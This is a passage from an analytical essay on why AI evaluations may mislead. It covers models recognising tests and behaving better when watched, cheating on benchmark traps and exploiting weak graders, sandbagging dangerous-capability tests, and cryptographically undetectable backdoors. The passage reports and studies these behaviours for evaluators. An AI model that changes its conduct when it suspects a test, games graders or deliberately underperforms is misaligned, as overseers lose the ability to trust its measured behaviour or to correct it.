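AISI's figure is closest to $r$, although considering that something might be a test is weaker than believing it. The figure doesn't give $s$ or $a_T - a_U$. If the model also wondered about tests in 96% of its ordinary work, or if it acted no differently when it noticed a test, its score would be accurate. If $s$ were 10% and the model behaved well 10 percentage points more often when it suspected a test, the test would overstate its good behavior by 8.6 points. Adding more questions would not reduce this error.

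*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) separately examines whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they can. The 96% figure measures the tendency. A model that never mentions tests might still be able to recognize them, so a low figure would not be very reassuring. It may become even less reassuring, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening.

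### Does recognition change what models do?

Anthropic has looked for signs that awareness of being tested affects a model's choices. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of safety audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices. That change is $a_T - a_U$ in the formula.

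*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that contained a tempting shortcut. When a line was added at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%.

Across all the traps in peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a Terminal-Bench task that was not designed as a trap, and peralice has the impression that the two models exploit weak graders about equally. If that is right, the benchmark made Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and peralice tried the added line on only one task.

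OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, where an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

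These results may be compatible. peralice's line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hints at its purpose, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that hint more than to the word "benchmark". Either way, a verifier can't assume that recognising a test always raises a model's score, and can't correct for recognition by taking a few points off every score.

### New questions in a familiar style

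Keeping the questions secret, or writing them after the trainer has finalised the model, ensures that the model hasn't seen them. But a model that has read thousands of published tests can still recognise new test questions by their style. An exam question typically has four lettered options and no spelling mistakes, and a safety test may describe an invented company where everything relevant to one moral choice is in the first three emails.

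Hoeffding's bound requires the test questions and future questions to come from the same source. If the model can tell the sources apart, a test on 500 unseen questions accurately measures how it behaves on questions that look like tests, which may differ from how it behaves in use.

A model's ability to recognise a test is usually a minor problem when the test measures knowledge or skill. Recognising a mathematics exam doesn't teach the model any mathematics, although it might make the model work harder. Recognition matters most in tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it cheats or ignores a warning.

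The formula suggests two remedies. Trainers can try to bring $a_T - a_U$ to zero, so that the model behaves the same whether or not it detects signs of a test. cheema calls this evaluation invariance and notes that Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude. Evaluators can instead bring $r$ and $s$ together by making tests indistinguishable from ordinary work. The hospital could mix recordings with known transcripts into its normal workload, in the same format and at the usual times of day. This is harder for outside evaluators, who rarely have real records, and nobody can safely test for dangerous mistakes by letting an agent actually make them.

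OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes supplementing fixed tests with simulations of deployment, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of models recognising a test, but it finds faults only after the model is in use.

### When the trainer wants a low score

On most benchmarks, the company training the model gains from a high score. The incentive reverses on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, because a high score can delay a release or force the company to pay for more safeguards.

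It is hard for a model to score high on unseen questions without the capability, but it can easily score low on purpose. Most safeguards against inflated scores therefore do little to prevent deliberately low ones. If a model could answer 70% of the questions but gives right answers to only 20%, a zero-knowledge proof of the 20% is valid, and an enclave will sign it. Schnabl and colleagues name deliberate underperformance as a problem for audits, but an attestation can't detect it because it shows only what the model answered.

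AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when prompted, but it had no evidence that they do so spontaneously, according to a January summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Several of the models discussed here are newer than that summary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common.

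A model that isn't deliberately underperforming can also score low because the trainer tested it with few tools and a small reasoning budget. When testing for a dangerous capability, the evaluator should therefore choose the configuration and make it at least as strong as any that customers will be able to use. A regulator can then use the committed file to check that the product doesn't exceed what the evaluator tested. This check fails for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and add tools or train it further.

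### Hidden behaviour that no ordinary test will find

A trainer could also deliberately plant hidden behaviour in a model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can do this so that testers who can only query the model cannot feasibly detect it. The altered model gives the same answers as a normal one on any input a tester could realistically come up with, but behaves differently on inputs the trainer knows how to make. For some simple kinds of model, they showed that even a tester with the weights and training data could not find the alteration.

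The statistics of held-out data still hold. If a model answers 500 questions drawn at random from a source without a harmful reply, a verifier can be 95% confident that it gives harmful replies to fewer than 0.6% of questions from that source. That bound is useful to a hospital whose recordings resemble the test, but it gives no protection against someone who knows the special inputs, because they don't choose their questions at random.

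The theorem proves that such a model is possible, not that any company has built one. But it means that a verifier who suspects the trainer of planting hidden behaviour can't find out by asking more test questions, even secret ones. A weight hash doesn't help either, because the tested model and the model in use would be identical, including any hidden behaviour. The verifier would need evidence about how the trainer made the model, such as a proof of training or an account from an independent party who watched it.
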